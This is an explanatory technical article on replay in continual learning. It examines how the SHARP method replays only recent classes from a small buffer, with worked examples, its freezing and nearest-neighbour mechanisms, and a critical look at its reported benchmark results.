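# Replaying only recent classes in continual learning: small memories, overfitting and the comparison with the hippocampus

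## What is replay, and why does a small memory force a choice between classes?

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in sequence, without free access to earlier data. A neural network that learns one group of categories and then trains on another tends to forget the first quickly and almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on all their data because of this, despite the expense.

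Replay is probably the most common remedy. The designer keeps a small store of earlier examples, called the buffer, and mixes some of them into all later training. The technique was partly inspired by the reactivation of past activity patterns in the brain's hippocampus, which is also called replay. *Replay in Deep Learning* (Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes the hippocampus as critical for turning short-term memories into long-term ones.

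A buffer usually has a fixed size, while the number of categories keeps growing. The designer eventually has to choose between storing a few examples of every category and storing many examples of the latest ones. In *SHARP*, Gurbuz, Moorman and Dovrolis (2023) chose to store many examples of the latest categories. They argued that keeping very few examples per category can lead to overfitting, where a model fits the stored examples so closely that it becomes less accurate on unseen ones, and that the brain also favours recent events.

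### Ten digits, two at a time

The usual toy problem uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training (about 6,000 per digit) and 10,000 for testing. Researchers divide the ten digits into five pairs and train the network on one pair at a time. Each pair makes up one episode, which many papers call a "task". At the end, the network receives an image of any digit and has to choose among all ten.

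This is an instance of class-incremental learning, in which new classes keep arriving and the model must distinguish all the classes seen so far without being told which episode an input belongs to. Episode *b* brings a dataset whose labels come from a set *Y_b*, and the sets for different episodes do not overlap. After episode *b*, the model must map any input to one label in *Y_1* ∪ … ∪ *Y_b*.

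Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, trained networks on the five pairs in sequence with no protection against forgetting. When the networks were told at test time which pair an image came from, and so had to choose between only two digits, their average accuracy was 84.32%. When they had to choose among all ten, it was 19.89%, almost exactly what a network would score by getting the last two digits always right and the other eight always wrong.

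The same network reached 98.17% accuracy when it trained on all ten digits at once for the same total number of steps, so it was large enough to learn them all. This is joint training, which papers on continual learning use as the upper bound.

### Why new classes overwrite old ones

A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The standard training procedure, gradient descent, measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it. If the batch holds only 2s and 3s, the loss doesn't include errors on 0s and 1s, so nothing keeps the weights near values that worked for them. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the effects of these small shifts on older material would mostly cancel out. A few years later, McCloskey and Cohen, and then Ratcliff, showed that they do not, and that even a little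 training on new data drastically damages what the network learned before.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the output layer. A typical classifier computes a score *z_k* for each class *k* and converts the scores into probabilities, *p_k* = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*). Its loss on an example of class *y* is −log *p_y*. The derivative of this loss with respect to *z_k* is *p_k* − 1 for the correct class and *p_k* for every other class. While the data contain only 2s and 3s, "0" is never correct, so its derivative is always positive, and the direct effect of every training step is to lower the score for "0". Soon the network almost never answers "0", whatever the image. The earlier layers also shift towards features that separate a 2 from a 3.

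Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier digits, scored 20.64% on the ten-way test, barely above no protection. Van de Ven and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that a network trained to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2, and preserving its old abilities does not teach it to. They suspect that class-incremental learning needs either replay, which brings classes from different episodes together during training, or a classifier that compares each test input with a stored template of every class.

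### One step of experience replay

Experience replay is the plainest form of the technique. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, give it as a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of new examples from the current episode (ten, in their experiments).
2. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
3. Put the two batches together and take one gradient step on both.
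4. Update the buffer, using some rule to decide which of the new examples to store and which old ones to drop.

The third step is the one that reduces forgetting. The total loss is the loss on the new batch plus the loss on the replayed batch, sometimes with weights on the two terms, so the update combines the gradients from both. A change that would help with the 2s but ruin the 0s now raises the replayed part of the loss. Some of the examples are also labelled "0" again, so the score for "0" stops falling steadily.

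In experiments by van de Ven and colleagues on the split digits, a buffer with 100 images of each digit raised final accuracy from 19.89% to 88.79%. The buffer held 1,000 images in all, under 2% of the training set. Accuracy was still about nine points below that of joint training.

### Deciding what to store

The most common rule for updating the buffer is reservoir sampling, which gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. The first *B* examples fill the *B* slots. When the *n*th example arrives after that, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to *n*. If the number is *B* or lower, the new example replaces the one in the slot with that number; otherwise, the algorithm discards the new example. The new example therefore enters the buffer with probability *B*/*n*. An older example was in the buffer with probability *B*/(*n* − 1) and, if there, stays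 with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so the probability that it is still in the buffer is also *B*/*n*.

The rule doesn't require knowing how long the stream will last or where episodes begin and end. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) used it to sample a stream of 900 million frames from simulated environments and found only slightly more forgetting with a buffer of five million frames than with one of 450 million.

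Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being stored, but it can still leave some classes out of the buffer. With 50 slots and 26 equally common classes, the chance that a given class has no example in the buffer is about (25/26)^50, or 14%, so on average three or four classes would be missing. Chaudhry and colleagues found that when the memory had very few slots per class, reservoir sampling often dropped some of the earlier classes altogether.

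A class-balanced buffer avoids this by giving each class the same number of slots. One version, the ring buffer, divides the space equally among all the classes at the outset and keeps the most recent examples of each, so slots stay empty until their class appears. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, instead divide the space among the classes seen so far, so old classes lose slots as new ones arrive. They reject storing a fixed number of examples per class because the buffer would then grow with every episode.

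### Fifty slots and twenty-six letters

A class-balanced buffer with *B* slots gives each of its *C* stored classes *B*/*C* slots, and this share shrinks as *C* grows with each new class.

Recent-only replay restricts the buffer to classes from the last *m* episodes (the window). If each episode brings *c* classes, each class's share of a buffer of size *B* is *B*/(*mc*). This share doesn't depend on the number of classes seen so far, so it is the same at the hundredth episode as at the third.

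Gurbuz and colleagues gave their method 50 slots for a sequence of 26 handwritten letters. Suppose the letters arrive two at a time, in thirteen episodes. The shares available for replay are then:

| Episode under way | Past letters | Slots each, all past letters kept | Slots each, last two episodes kept (*m* = 2) | Slots each, last episode kept (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
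| 3 | 4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 9 | 16 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 13 | 24 | 2.1 | 12.5 | 25 |

By the end, a buffer that keeps every class holds about 2 examples per letter, while one that keeps only recent classes holds about 25. The two policies are identical in the second episode, and in the third a window of two episodes still covers every earlier class. The choice only starts to matter on longer sequences, so a benchmark with five episodes, such as the split digits, puts much less strain on a buffer that keeps every class than a benchmark with thirteen does.

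The larger share for each replayed class leaves the other past classes with no slots, which the formula doesn't show. In episode 13, with a window of one, two past letters have 25 slots each and the other twenty-two have none, so replay cannot be what keeps those twenty-two recognisable.

A third option is a bigger buffer. Storing 25 examples of each of the 26 letters would take 650 slots, or about half a megabyte at 784 bytes per image (28 × 28 pixels, one byte each). Even the entire MNIST training set takes up only about 47 megabytes, so disk space is no reason to delete handwritten letters. The limit of 50 slots stands in for constraints that apply in other settings, and it matters which constraint it is meant to represent.

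### Storage, training time and permission

Most papers limit storage. This limit is real for a small device that learns on the spot, but less often for a data centre. *Continual Learning* (2023), a paper on the field's applications, finds that the cost of memory is a popular argument for tiny buffers but often irrelevant in practice. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) goes further and argues for storing everything, as long as computation is limited.

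When storage is the limit, counting stored examples can mislead because they differ in size. In one set-up, Gurbuz and colleagues stored a network's internal activations, which took 4,096 bytes per example, compared with 3,072 for the raw colour image. They therefore compared methods by megabytes. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call for a single memory budget across all methods, since inconsistent accounting makes fair comparison difficult.

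More storage does not reduce training time. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* that real systems are limited mainly by computation and time. Experience replay adds little time to each training step. On one image benchmark, training took Chaudhry and colleagues 116 seconds with replay and 87 without. They replayed ten examples per step whatever the size of the buffer, so a bigger buffer did not slow the step, but more and more classes had to share those ten places.

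In *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning*, Krawczyk and Gepperth distinguish two ways of deciding how many old examples to replay. Constant replay uses as many old examples as new ones. Balanced replay adds old examples until every class is equally common in training.

In episode 13 of the letters example, with every past letter in the buffer, constant replay makes each of the two new letters a quarter of the training material and each of the 24 old ones a forty-eighth, a twelfth as much. Under balanced replay, the old letters make up 92% of the material, and each episode takes longer to train than the one before. Over all thirteen episodes, with equal numbers of examples per letter and equal numbers of passes, balanced replay requires about 3.6 times as much training as constant replay.

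A window of one episode avoids this dilemma, because its four letters each get a quarter of the replay and the compute needed for training stays constant. Replaying only recent classes can therefore make sense even with unlimited disk space, but this argument is about limiting compute and is unrelated to overfitting to a small memory.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, give privacy as one reason why storing old data is not always possible, and Gurbuz and colleagues point to applications that cannot hold users' data indefinitely. A rule against indefinite storage limits how long data can be kept rather than how much, so even ten photographs from last year may break it. A buffer that discards old episodes can comply, but one that keeps two examples of every class cannot, however small it is. If the rule forbids storing any user data, neither buffer is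 allowed.

Emptying the buffer does not necessarily remove every trace of the data. *Continual Learning* points out that others can sometimes recover training data from the finished model, and that an order to remove someone's data may require retraining from scratch, which defeats the purpose of continual learning.

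## How can a network rehearse only its latest classes and still recognise older ones?

SHARP, a method by Gurbuz and colleagues, protects classes that are no longer in the buffer in two ways. It freezes the parts of the network that learned them, so later training cannot alter those parts. It also stores a few of the network's outputs for every class and compares new images with them at test time. Replay mainly protects what a part has learned during the short period before that part is frozen.

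### Splitting the network in two

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers of units. A unit adds up the outputs of units in the previous layer, each multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. In SHARP, the unit's output, called its activation, is this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, each filter counts as one unit and its activation is a grid of numbers.

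SHARP splits the network's layers into an early module, G, and a later one, F. For an image *x*, G produces activations *h* = G(*x*), and F turns those into a final representation *z* = F(*h*). In the network for handwritten characters, G has two convolutional layers with 16 filters each, and F has two layers with 500 units each.

The buffer, which Gurbuz and colleagues call the short-term memory, stores *h* instead of the image. It covers the last *m* episodes, and *m* is 1 in all their main experiments. SHARP divides the slots equally among the classes in the buffer and fills them with randomly chosen examples. It also quantises the stored values, rounding each number to one of 256 levels so that it fits in a single byte.

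For a handwritten character, *h* consists of sixteen 7 × 7 grids, which take up 784 bytes. The original image is the same size, so storing activations in the 50 slots saves no memory. Gurbuz and colleagues preferred activations partly because the brain also seems to replay processed patterns.

At each training step, SHARP passes a batch of *n* new images through G, draws *n* stored activations from the short-term memory, and feeds all 2*n* activations to F. The stored activations skip G, so replay retrains only F on earlier classes. Splitting the network earlier would let replay train more layers, but activations from earlier layers usually take up more memory.

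SHARP also makes the network sparse by removing a random 60% of the connections in each layer before training starts. It leaves the first layer intact because the units there have so few inputs that some would lose all of them. In a fully connected layer, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so one changed weight can affect everything after it. Sparse connections make it possible to separate the units that learned old classes from those learning new ones.

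### Choosing units by their activity

SHARP gives every unit a rank. Units of rank 0 are idle and reserved for future episodes, while units of rank 1 are recruited for the current episode. When an episode ends, every rank above 0 rises by one, so a unit's rank shows how long ago it was recruited. During episode *e*, a unit recruited in episode *s* has rank *e* − *s* + 1.

Training within an episode runs in phases. The letters take fifteen, each with three passes through the data. Before each phase, SHARP chooses the rank-1 units in every layer afresh. It runs 1,024 examples from the current episode through the network and adds up each unit's activations. It then picks the smallest set of new units that, together with the units from earlier episodes, produces at least a fraction *τ* of the layer's total activation.

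In symbols, let *a_i* be the summed activation of unit *i*, *A* the total for the layer, and *O* the set of units with rank 2 or higher. From the units of rank 0 or 1, SHARP picks the smallest set *S* for which

Σ_{i∈S} *a_i* ≥ *τA* − Σ_{i∈O} *a_i*.

It adds the most active units first and stops when their total activity reaches the target. This gives the smallest possible set, because the most active units have the largest total of any set their size.

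Suppose a layer's activations add up to 100. Units from earlier episodes account for 40, and the seven remaining units for 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4. With *τ* = 0.6, the new units have to supply at least 20, so SHARP recruits the first two. With *τ* = 0.9, they have to supply at least 50, which takes five units. If the older units supplied 60 and *τ* were 0.6, SHARP would recruit none, because the existing units would already respond strongly enough to the new classes.

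The fraction *τ* starts near 1 and falls during the episode. In phase *p* it equals ½(1 + cos((*p* + 1)π/30)), down to a minimum that the designer sets (0.6 for the letters). Activations fluctuate early in training, so SHARP selects many units at first and fewer later. Units that are not selected return to rank 0.

Gurbuz and Dovrolis (2022) had already used almost the same rule in *NISPA*, and they gave two reasons for it. First, when they removed the most active units from a network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy fell much more than when they removed others, which suggests that activity is a fair measure of importance. Second, activity is very uneven. A unit outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, so most units are almost inactive and a few produce most of the activation. A small set can therefore meet the target and leave many units free.

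### One-way connections

A unit's output depends on its incoming weights and on all the earlier units that feed into it, directly or indirectly, so freezing only its incoming weights does not preserve what it does. If a unit recognises the loop of a 0 by combining several edge detectors, retraining one of those detectors also changes what the unit responds to.

SHARP prevents this by rewiring the network after each selection. It removes all connections from rank-0 units to rank-1 units, then adds the same number of new connections to the layer, so the density stays constant. The new connections can start from any unit but always lead into rank-0 units, and their initial weight is zero.

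As a result, no path runs from a lower-ranked unit to a higher-ranked one. The units recruited in episode 1 have no inputs from the idle units. Later recruits all come from this idle pool, so they have no connections into the episode-1 units, and new connections never lead into a unit that has already been recruited. All ranks above 0 rise together, so the order never reverses.

Training can therefore change newer units without affecting older ones. Newer units can still take input from older ones, so a unit learning to recognise a 6 can use a curve detector from episode 1.

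### When a unit freezes

At the end of each episode, once the ranks have risen, SHARP freezes the incoming connections of two groups of units:

- in F, all units whose rank is above *m* + 1
- in G, all units whose rank is above 1

The modules have different limits because only F receives replay. A unit in F can safely keep learning while replay still covers its original classes, but a unit in G can safely learn only until its own episode ends.

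The table follows units recruited in episode 1, with digits arriving in pairs and *m* = 1:

| Episode | New digits | Replayed digits | Rank | Unit in F | Unit in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | none | 1 | learning | learning |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | still adjustable | frozen |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 3 | frozen | frozen |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 4 | frozen | frozen |

The unit in F learns from 0s and 1s in episode 1. In episode 2, it can also adjust to the 2s and 3s, while replayed 0s and 1s preserve its original function. The short-term memory then drops the 0s and 1s. The unit's rank rises to 3, which is above *m* + 1 = 2, and its inputs freeze permanently. Every unit that feeds it has the same or a higher rank, so those units freeze at the same time or have already frozen.

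In general, a unit that joins F in episode *s* can change until the end of episode *s* + *m*. The window therefore determines both how many classes share the short-term memory and how long units stay adjustable, so an experiment that varies *m* in SHARP can't isolate the effect of the per-class share.

Freezing uses up the network's capacity, because a frozen unit cannot change its function. For long sequences, Gurbuz and colleagues recommend a lower minimum for *τ*, which recruits fewer units per episode but somewhat reduces accuracy.

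### Why old activations remain usable

Training in episode 2 changes parts of G, but the short-term memory still holds activations that G produced at the end of episode 1. Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, used the term ageing for this growing mismatch between stored activations and what the network would now produce for the same image. They froze the weights of the early layers after the first batch and let only some normalisation statistics there adapt. They still lost about four percentage points of accuracy compared with replaying images, and they traced the loss to ageing.

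Freezing the early part of the network avoids the problem. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze an encoder pretrained on a large image collection. In their preliminary tests, replaying stored internal states became ineffective when the encoder drifted. This solution needs a suitable pretrained encoder, which SHARP was meant to do without.

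SHARP lets G change but keeps part of each stored activation valid. In the stored activation of a 0 from episode 1, for example, some numbers come from units in G that SHARP recruited during that episode. It then freezes those units and everything that feeds them, so they will always produce the same numbers for the same image. The other numbers come from idle units. SHARP gives these units new random weights before episode 2, so their stored values are out of date by the time it begins.

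The outdated numbers don't reach the units in F that learned the 0s, because those units have no connections from idle units or from units that joined after them. They receive only the valid part of the stored activation, so replay still gives them accurate input.

Units that join F in episode 2, however, can have inputs from new units in G, so a replayed 0 reaches them as a mixture of valid and outdated numbers. These newer units learn to tell a 2 from a 0 partly from signals that a real 0 would no longer produce. The argument from Gurbuz and colleagues covers only the older units.

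### Training without a classification layer

SHARP trains the network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, using the supervised contrastive loss developed in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020). SHARP has no layer that scores classes, so new classes cannot lower the scores of old ones.

SHARP takes the 2*n* final representations in a batch, sets the outputs of idle units to zero and scales each representation to length 1. The dot product *z_i* · *z_j* then measures how similar two of them are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For each representation *i*, let *P*(*i*) be the set of other representations in the batch with the same class. The loss for *i* is

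ℒ_i = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(*z_i* · *z_p* / *λ*) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(*z_i* · *z_a* / *λ*) ],

and the total loss is the sum over the batch. The fraction inside the logarithm is large when *i* is much closer to *p* than to the rest of the batch. The temperature *λ*, between 0.05 and 0.2 in SHARP, determines how strongly small differences in similarity count.

For example, suppose a batch contains two 2s and two 3s. If the first 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to the other 2 and 0.5 to each 3, then with *λ* = 0.1 the fraction is about 0.96 and the loss about 0.04. If all three similarities are the same, the fraction is a third and the loss is 1.1. Gradient descent moves the representations from the second arrangement towards the first.

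The loss can only separate classes that occur in the same batch. With *m* = 1, these are the classes of the current episode and the one before it. Ten digits form 45 pairs, of which 5 share an episode and 16 lie in neighbouring episodes. The two classes in each of the other 24 pairs, such as 0 and 6, never occur in the same batch. With 26 letters in thirteen episodes, this is true of 264 of the 325 pairs, or 81%.

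Nie and colleagues also use a supervised contrastive term, but their batches include all the old classes. They can do this because they store the averages and variances of a few clusters of internal states for each class, rather than examples, and generate new states from these as needed.

### The long-term memory

SHARP needs another way to tell a 0 from a 6, so it uses a second store, the long-term memory. At the end of each episode, it passes a random selection of activations from the short-term memory through F and stores the resulting representations, 25 per class for handwritten characters and 50 per class for colour photographs. When the short-term memory later drops a class, that class's entries stay in the long-term memory.

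SHARP classifies a test image *x* by the *k*-nearest-neighbours method. It computes *z* = F(G(*x*)) and finds the nearest long-term entries, usually five, which determine the class. Khosla and colleagues had instead trained an ordinary linear classifier on the finished representations, which would bring back the layer that SHARP is designed to avoid.

The comparison uses only units that had learned the entry's class. Each entry *c_j* has a mask *m_j*, a list of ones and zeros that marks which dimensions to keep. For a 0, the mask keeps the outputs of final-layer units recruited in episode 1 and discards the rest, which did not learn from new images of 0s and may change later. SHARP applies the same mask to the test representation and computes the distance

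‖*φ*(*c_j* ∗ *m_j*) − *φ*(*z* ∗ *m_j*)‖²,

where ∗ multiplies the two lists element by element and *φ* scales the result to length 1.

Units in F can still change for one more episode after they join, so an entry that SHARP made for a 0 at the end of episode 1 would soon be slightly out of date. According to the pseudocode, however, SHARP creates entries for every class in the short-term memory before it deletes the oldest classes. The 0s are therefore still there at the end of episode 2, when the units that recognise them have just frozen. SHARP can then remake their entries with the final weights, and after that neither the entries nor those units change.

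The network can still get worse at recognising 0s. A given image of a 0 will always produce the same values in the masked dimensions, but each episode adds entries for new classes, which might be closer to that image than the 0 entries are. The network can also mistake a 6 for a 0, because the units behind the 0 entries never learned to tell the two apart and may respond to both in much the same way. Freezing preserves what the network learned about a class, but it doesn't add the distinctions that later classes require.

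The long-term memory also grows with every class, unlike the short-term memory. Gurbuz and colleagues left it out of their memory budget because they considered its size negligible, but this assumption is doubtful for the letters. After 26 letters, the long-term memory holds 650 entries with up to 500 numbers each, while the short-term memory takes 39,200 bytes. Even at one byte per number, the long-term memory would be larger if its entries averaged more than about 60 numbers.

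SHARP deletes the activations of old examples from its buffer, but it keeps representations derived from individual examples indefinitely. A rule against keeping users' data could well apply to those representations, which weakens the privacy argument for replaying only recent classes.

### How much depends on replay

In the thirteenth episode of the letters example, the units recruited in episodes 1 to 11 are all frozen. Replay protects the units in F that joined in episode 12, the only older units that can still change. It also gives the loss earlier letters to contrast with the new ones. Recognition of the twenty-two letters from episodes 1 to 11 depends entirely on frozen weights and long-term entries.

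In an ordinary network, where nothing is frozen, a buffer holding only recent classes would leave those letters unprotected from forgetting. SHARP's results therefore can't show that replaying only recent classes is enough by itself.

A later method by the same researchers, *NICE* (Gurbuz, Moorman and Dovrolis, 2024), supports this reading. It gives units "ages" that work much like SHARP's ranks, freezes each unit after its own episode and uses no replay. To choose among classes, NICE first estimates which episode an image belongs to. It does this by storing which units were strongly active for a few examples from each episode and fitting a chain of simple statistical classifiers to these records.

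On 26 letters learned in thirteen episodes, NICE reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the best of eight replay methods with the same memory budget. With four times the memory, NICE reached 71.7% and the best replay method 78.6%. Freezing can evidently preserve old classes about as well as replay from a very small buffer, but replaying all of them works better when more memory is available.

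A network with frozen units still needs a good way to choose between classes from different episodes. NISPA also froze its important units, but it required a label at test time showing which episode each image came from. When Gurbuz and Dovrolis extended it to class-incremental learning, they had to store and replay a few examples of previous classes. SHARP's long-term memory and NICE's episode detector are two ways to choose between classes from different episodes.

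Other researchers still work on freezing without replay. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use a measure from game theory to estimate each unit's contribution and choose which units to freeze. In class-incremental learning on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method was 2.88 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method without a buffer.

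## What do the experiments on recent-only replay show?

With very little memory, SHARP matched or beat the best methods that replay every past class on four of five image datasets. But these 2023 tests compared whole methods, and SHARP differs from the others in much more than which classes it replays. In the only experiment that varied the window of recent episodes, two episodes worked slightly better than one, but several other things changed too. In a 2026 test without SHARP's frozen units, replaying only recent classes preserved the oldest classes less well than no replay did.

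### Five image collections, equal megabytes

Gurbuz and colleagues used five collections of small images. MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) have ten classes each, which arrived two at a time. EMNIST has 26 classes, one for each letter, with capital and lower-case forms combined. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, which arrived ten at a time. SHARP's window was one episode throughout.

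The rival methods all store images from every past class:

- ER is plain experience replay.
- DER also stores the network's outputs for each image and trains the network to keep reproducing them. FDR works in a similar way.
- iCaRL averages the network's representations of each class's stored images and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average. It chooses images whose average is close to that of the whole class.
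- A-GEM doesn't train on the stored images but uses them to correct the direction of each training step.

Every method had the same amount of replay memory, measured in megabytes. For the digits, clothing and letters, this was enough for 50 images or 50 of SHARP's activations. For the colour photographs, SHARP's activations take up more space than the images, so it stored fewer examples than the other methods (1,000 against about 1,334 on CIFAR-100), but it still had many more of each class it replayed. In the last episode of CIFAR-100, SHARP had 100 examples for each of ten classes, while an even split of the other methods' memory gives about 15 for each of 90.

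The table shows percentage accuracy on all classes after the last episode, with the variation between runs. FDR and A-GEM scored below DER on every collection.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 98.0 | 86.6 | 91.0 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| SHARP | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 72.5 ± 2.5 | 55.9 ± 3.1 | 46.3 ± 2.7 | 23.1 ± 0.2 |
| iCaRL | 85.1 ± 0.5 | 70.7 ± 0.7 | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 53.0 ± 0.8 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
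| DER | 82.7 ± 2.7 | 72.2 ± 0.4 | 44.6 ± 4.1 | 37.6 ± 0.9 | 16.6 ± 0.3 |
| ER | 69.1 ± 2.7 | 66.8 ± 1.6 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 32.8 ± 1.0 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| No protection | 19.8 | 16.6 | 3.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 |

Gurbuz and colleagues describe SHARP as significantly better everywhere except against iCaRL on CIFAR-10. On the clothing and letter datasets, though, SHARP is effectively tied with the runner-up, because its lead is less than one percentage point and well within the variation between its own runs. Its leads on MNIST and CIFAR-100 are clearer. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL leads by 6.7 points, which is more than any of SHARP's leads over a runner-up. Gurbuz and colleagues suggest that iCaRL's careful choice of images helps there because photographs of one class vary so much, whereas SHARP chooses its examples at random.

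On the letters, SHARP beats ER by 26 points and DER by 11, but it beats iCaRL by only 0.8. Recent-only replay should help most on this dataset, because the other methods end up with about two examples per class. Two examples per letter are evidently enough to nearly match SHARP if a method uses them well. SHARP and iCaRL are both about 35 points below joint training on the letters, while SHARP is only 10 points below it on the digits.

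### Half the memory, and double

Gurbuz and colleagues repeated the comparison for SHARP, iCaRL and DER with about half the standard memory and with double. Each cell gives accuracy with half, standard and double memory.

| Collection | SHARP | iCaRL | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.3 / 88.0 / 91.7 | 73.4 / 85.1 / 86.0 | 73.2 / 82.7 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.0 / 72.5 / 72.8 | 63.7 / 70.7 / 71.0 | 64.5 / 72.2 / 75.6 |
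| EMNIST | 55.8 / 55.9 / 61.1 | 55.1 / 55.1 / 59.8 | 34.5 / 44.6 / 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3 / 46.3 / 49.3 | 52.6 / 53.0 / 53.6 | 32.6 / 37.6 / 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.5 / 23.1 / 23.0 | 19.6 / 21.4 / 22.9 | 11.4 / 16.6 / 20.7 |

The MNIST results are the best support for replaying only recent classes. When memory fell from 50 slots to 26, SHARP lost 2.7 points and iCaRL lost 11.7. SHARP still had 13 examples of each digit it replayed, while in the last episode the other methods had about three examples of each of the eight past digits.

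The results on letters are different. With 26 slots, memory holds only one image per letter, yet iCaRL scored 55.1%, the same as with 50 slots. DER lost 10 points in the same test, so how much a small share per class hurts depends heavily on what the method does with the stored examples.

When memory doubled, DER gained more than SHARP on all five datasets. iCaRL gained more than SHARP only on CIFAR-100, the same on Fashion-MNIST and less on the other three, so the results only partly support Gurbuz and colleagues' claim that both methods benefit more than SHARP from the extra memory.

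DER's larger gains make sense because its extra slots go to all past classes. Its replayed examples become more like a random sample of the full dataset, and its training becomes more like joint training. SHARP's extra slots all go to the last episode's classes, which already have plenty of examples. By the end of the letters, doubling the memory takes DER from about two examples per letter to four, and SHARP from 25 per recent letter to 50. Some classes also never share a training batch in SHARP, and extra slots don't change that.

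### What the equal budget leaves out

The budget excludes SHARP's long-term memory. At one byte per number, its 650 entries for the letters could use up to 325,000 bytes, about eight times the size of the short-term memory. DER's stored outputs, which the budget also excludes, come to only 50 × 26 = 1,300 numbers.

The 325,000 figure is an upper bound, because SHARP's masks shorten the entries. Later letters have longer entries because they include the outputs of units from all earlier episodes. If SHARP recruits units at a steady rate, the average entry exceeds 60 numbers, the length at which the two memories are equal in size, once about 110 of the final layer's 500 units are in use.

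If so, SHARP used at least twice as much memory as the other methods on the letters, and it is fairer to compare its score with theirs at double the budget. iCaRL would then lead SHARP by 59.8% to 55.9%. On MNIST, SHARP's 88.0% would still be slightly ahead of DER's 87.3%, the best score with doubled memory.

SHARP also trained for longer than the other methods. It made 45 passes through the data for each group of letters, compared with their 20, and 75 for each group of photographs, compared with their 50. More passes might have improved the other methods' results or made them worse.

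Details of the set-up can matter more than the choice of method. When Gurbuz and colleagues tested replay methods on MNIST again for their 2024 method NICE, the memory held 46 images instead of 50. DER scored 67.6% instead of 82.7%, and iCaRL 79.7% instead of 85.1%. Four fewer images are unlikely to explain a drop of 15 points, and the network and training settings also differed. For SHARP, the researchers had tuned the rival methods and reported their best results on the official test sets, while for NICE they chose settings by accuracy on validation data. A lead of one or two points in either comparison is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

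### Starting from pretrained layers

A separate experiment came closer to comparing replay policies. Gurbuz and colleagues tested SHARP against REMIND, which stores compressed activations from every past class, and Brain-inspired Replay, which generates activations instead of storing them. Because those two methods need early layers that are already trained and frozen, all three methods started with layers pretrained on MNIST before learning the letters, and on CIFAR-10 before learning CIFAR-100. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

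REMIND matched or slightly beat SHARP when there were few classes, but SHARP overtook it as more classes arrived. Brain-inspired Replay did worse than both. Gurbuz and colleagues attribute SHARP's later lead to REMIND having to divide its memory among more and more classes.

Their argument predicts this pattern, and SHARP and REMIND replay activations from the same point in the network. However, SHARP also freezes later units and uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which REMIND does not, and both features could also become more useful as classes accumulate. On the letters, REMIND made only three passes per episode, while SHARP made 45.

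The researchers also removed two parts of the original REMIND, one that randomly alters the training images and one that blends stored activations with each other, because no other method in the comparison used such techniques. These techniques add variety to the stored material, so they might have reduced any overfitting.

### Changing the window

An appendix to the SHARP paper describes the most direct test of how far back replay should reach. SHARP learned the letters with 50 stored activations and a window *m* of between zero and four episodes. In their work on NICE, Gurbuz and colleagues divided the letters into thirteen episodes of two. If SHARP's episodes were the same, the window had these effects once enough episodes had passed to fill it:

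| *m* | Past letters in the buffer | Examples per letter | Letter pairs that ever share a batch (of 325) | Episodes in which a unit in F can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 13 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 61 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5 | 105 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.3 | 145 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.3 | 181 | 5 |

SHARP without replay did better than every version with replay in the second and third episodes, then quickly fell behind. By the end, accuracy was slightly higher with a window of two than with a window of one. It was noticeably lower with windows of three and four. According to Gurbuz and colleagues, the wider windows leave very few examples per class, which "can potentially lead to overfitting". They conclude that when a buffer can't hold many examples of every class, it should favour recent classes.

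Overwriting can't explain the decline without replay, because with *m* = 0 SHARP freezes every recruited unit at the end of its own episode. A more likely cause is that letters from different episodes never share a batch. So replay in SHARP may help mainly by contrasting new letters with earlier ones, rather than by protecting old knowledge.

This could also explain why a window of two did slightly better than a window of one, since it brings 44 more pairs of letters together. The difference might equally be due to chance, because SHARP's main result on the letters varied by about three points between runs.

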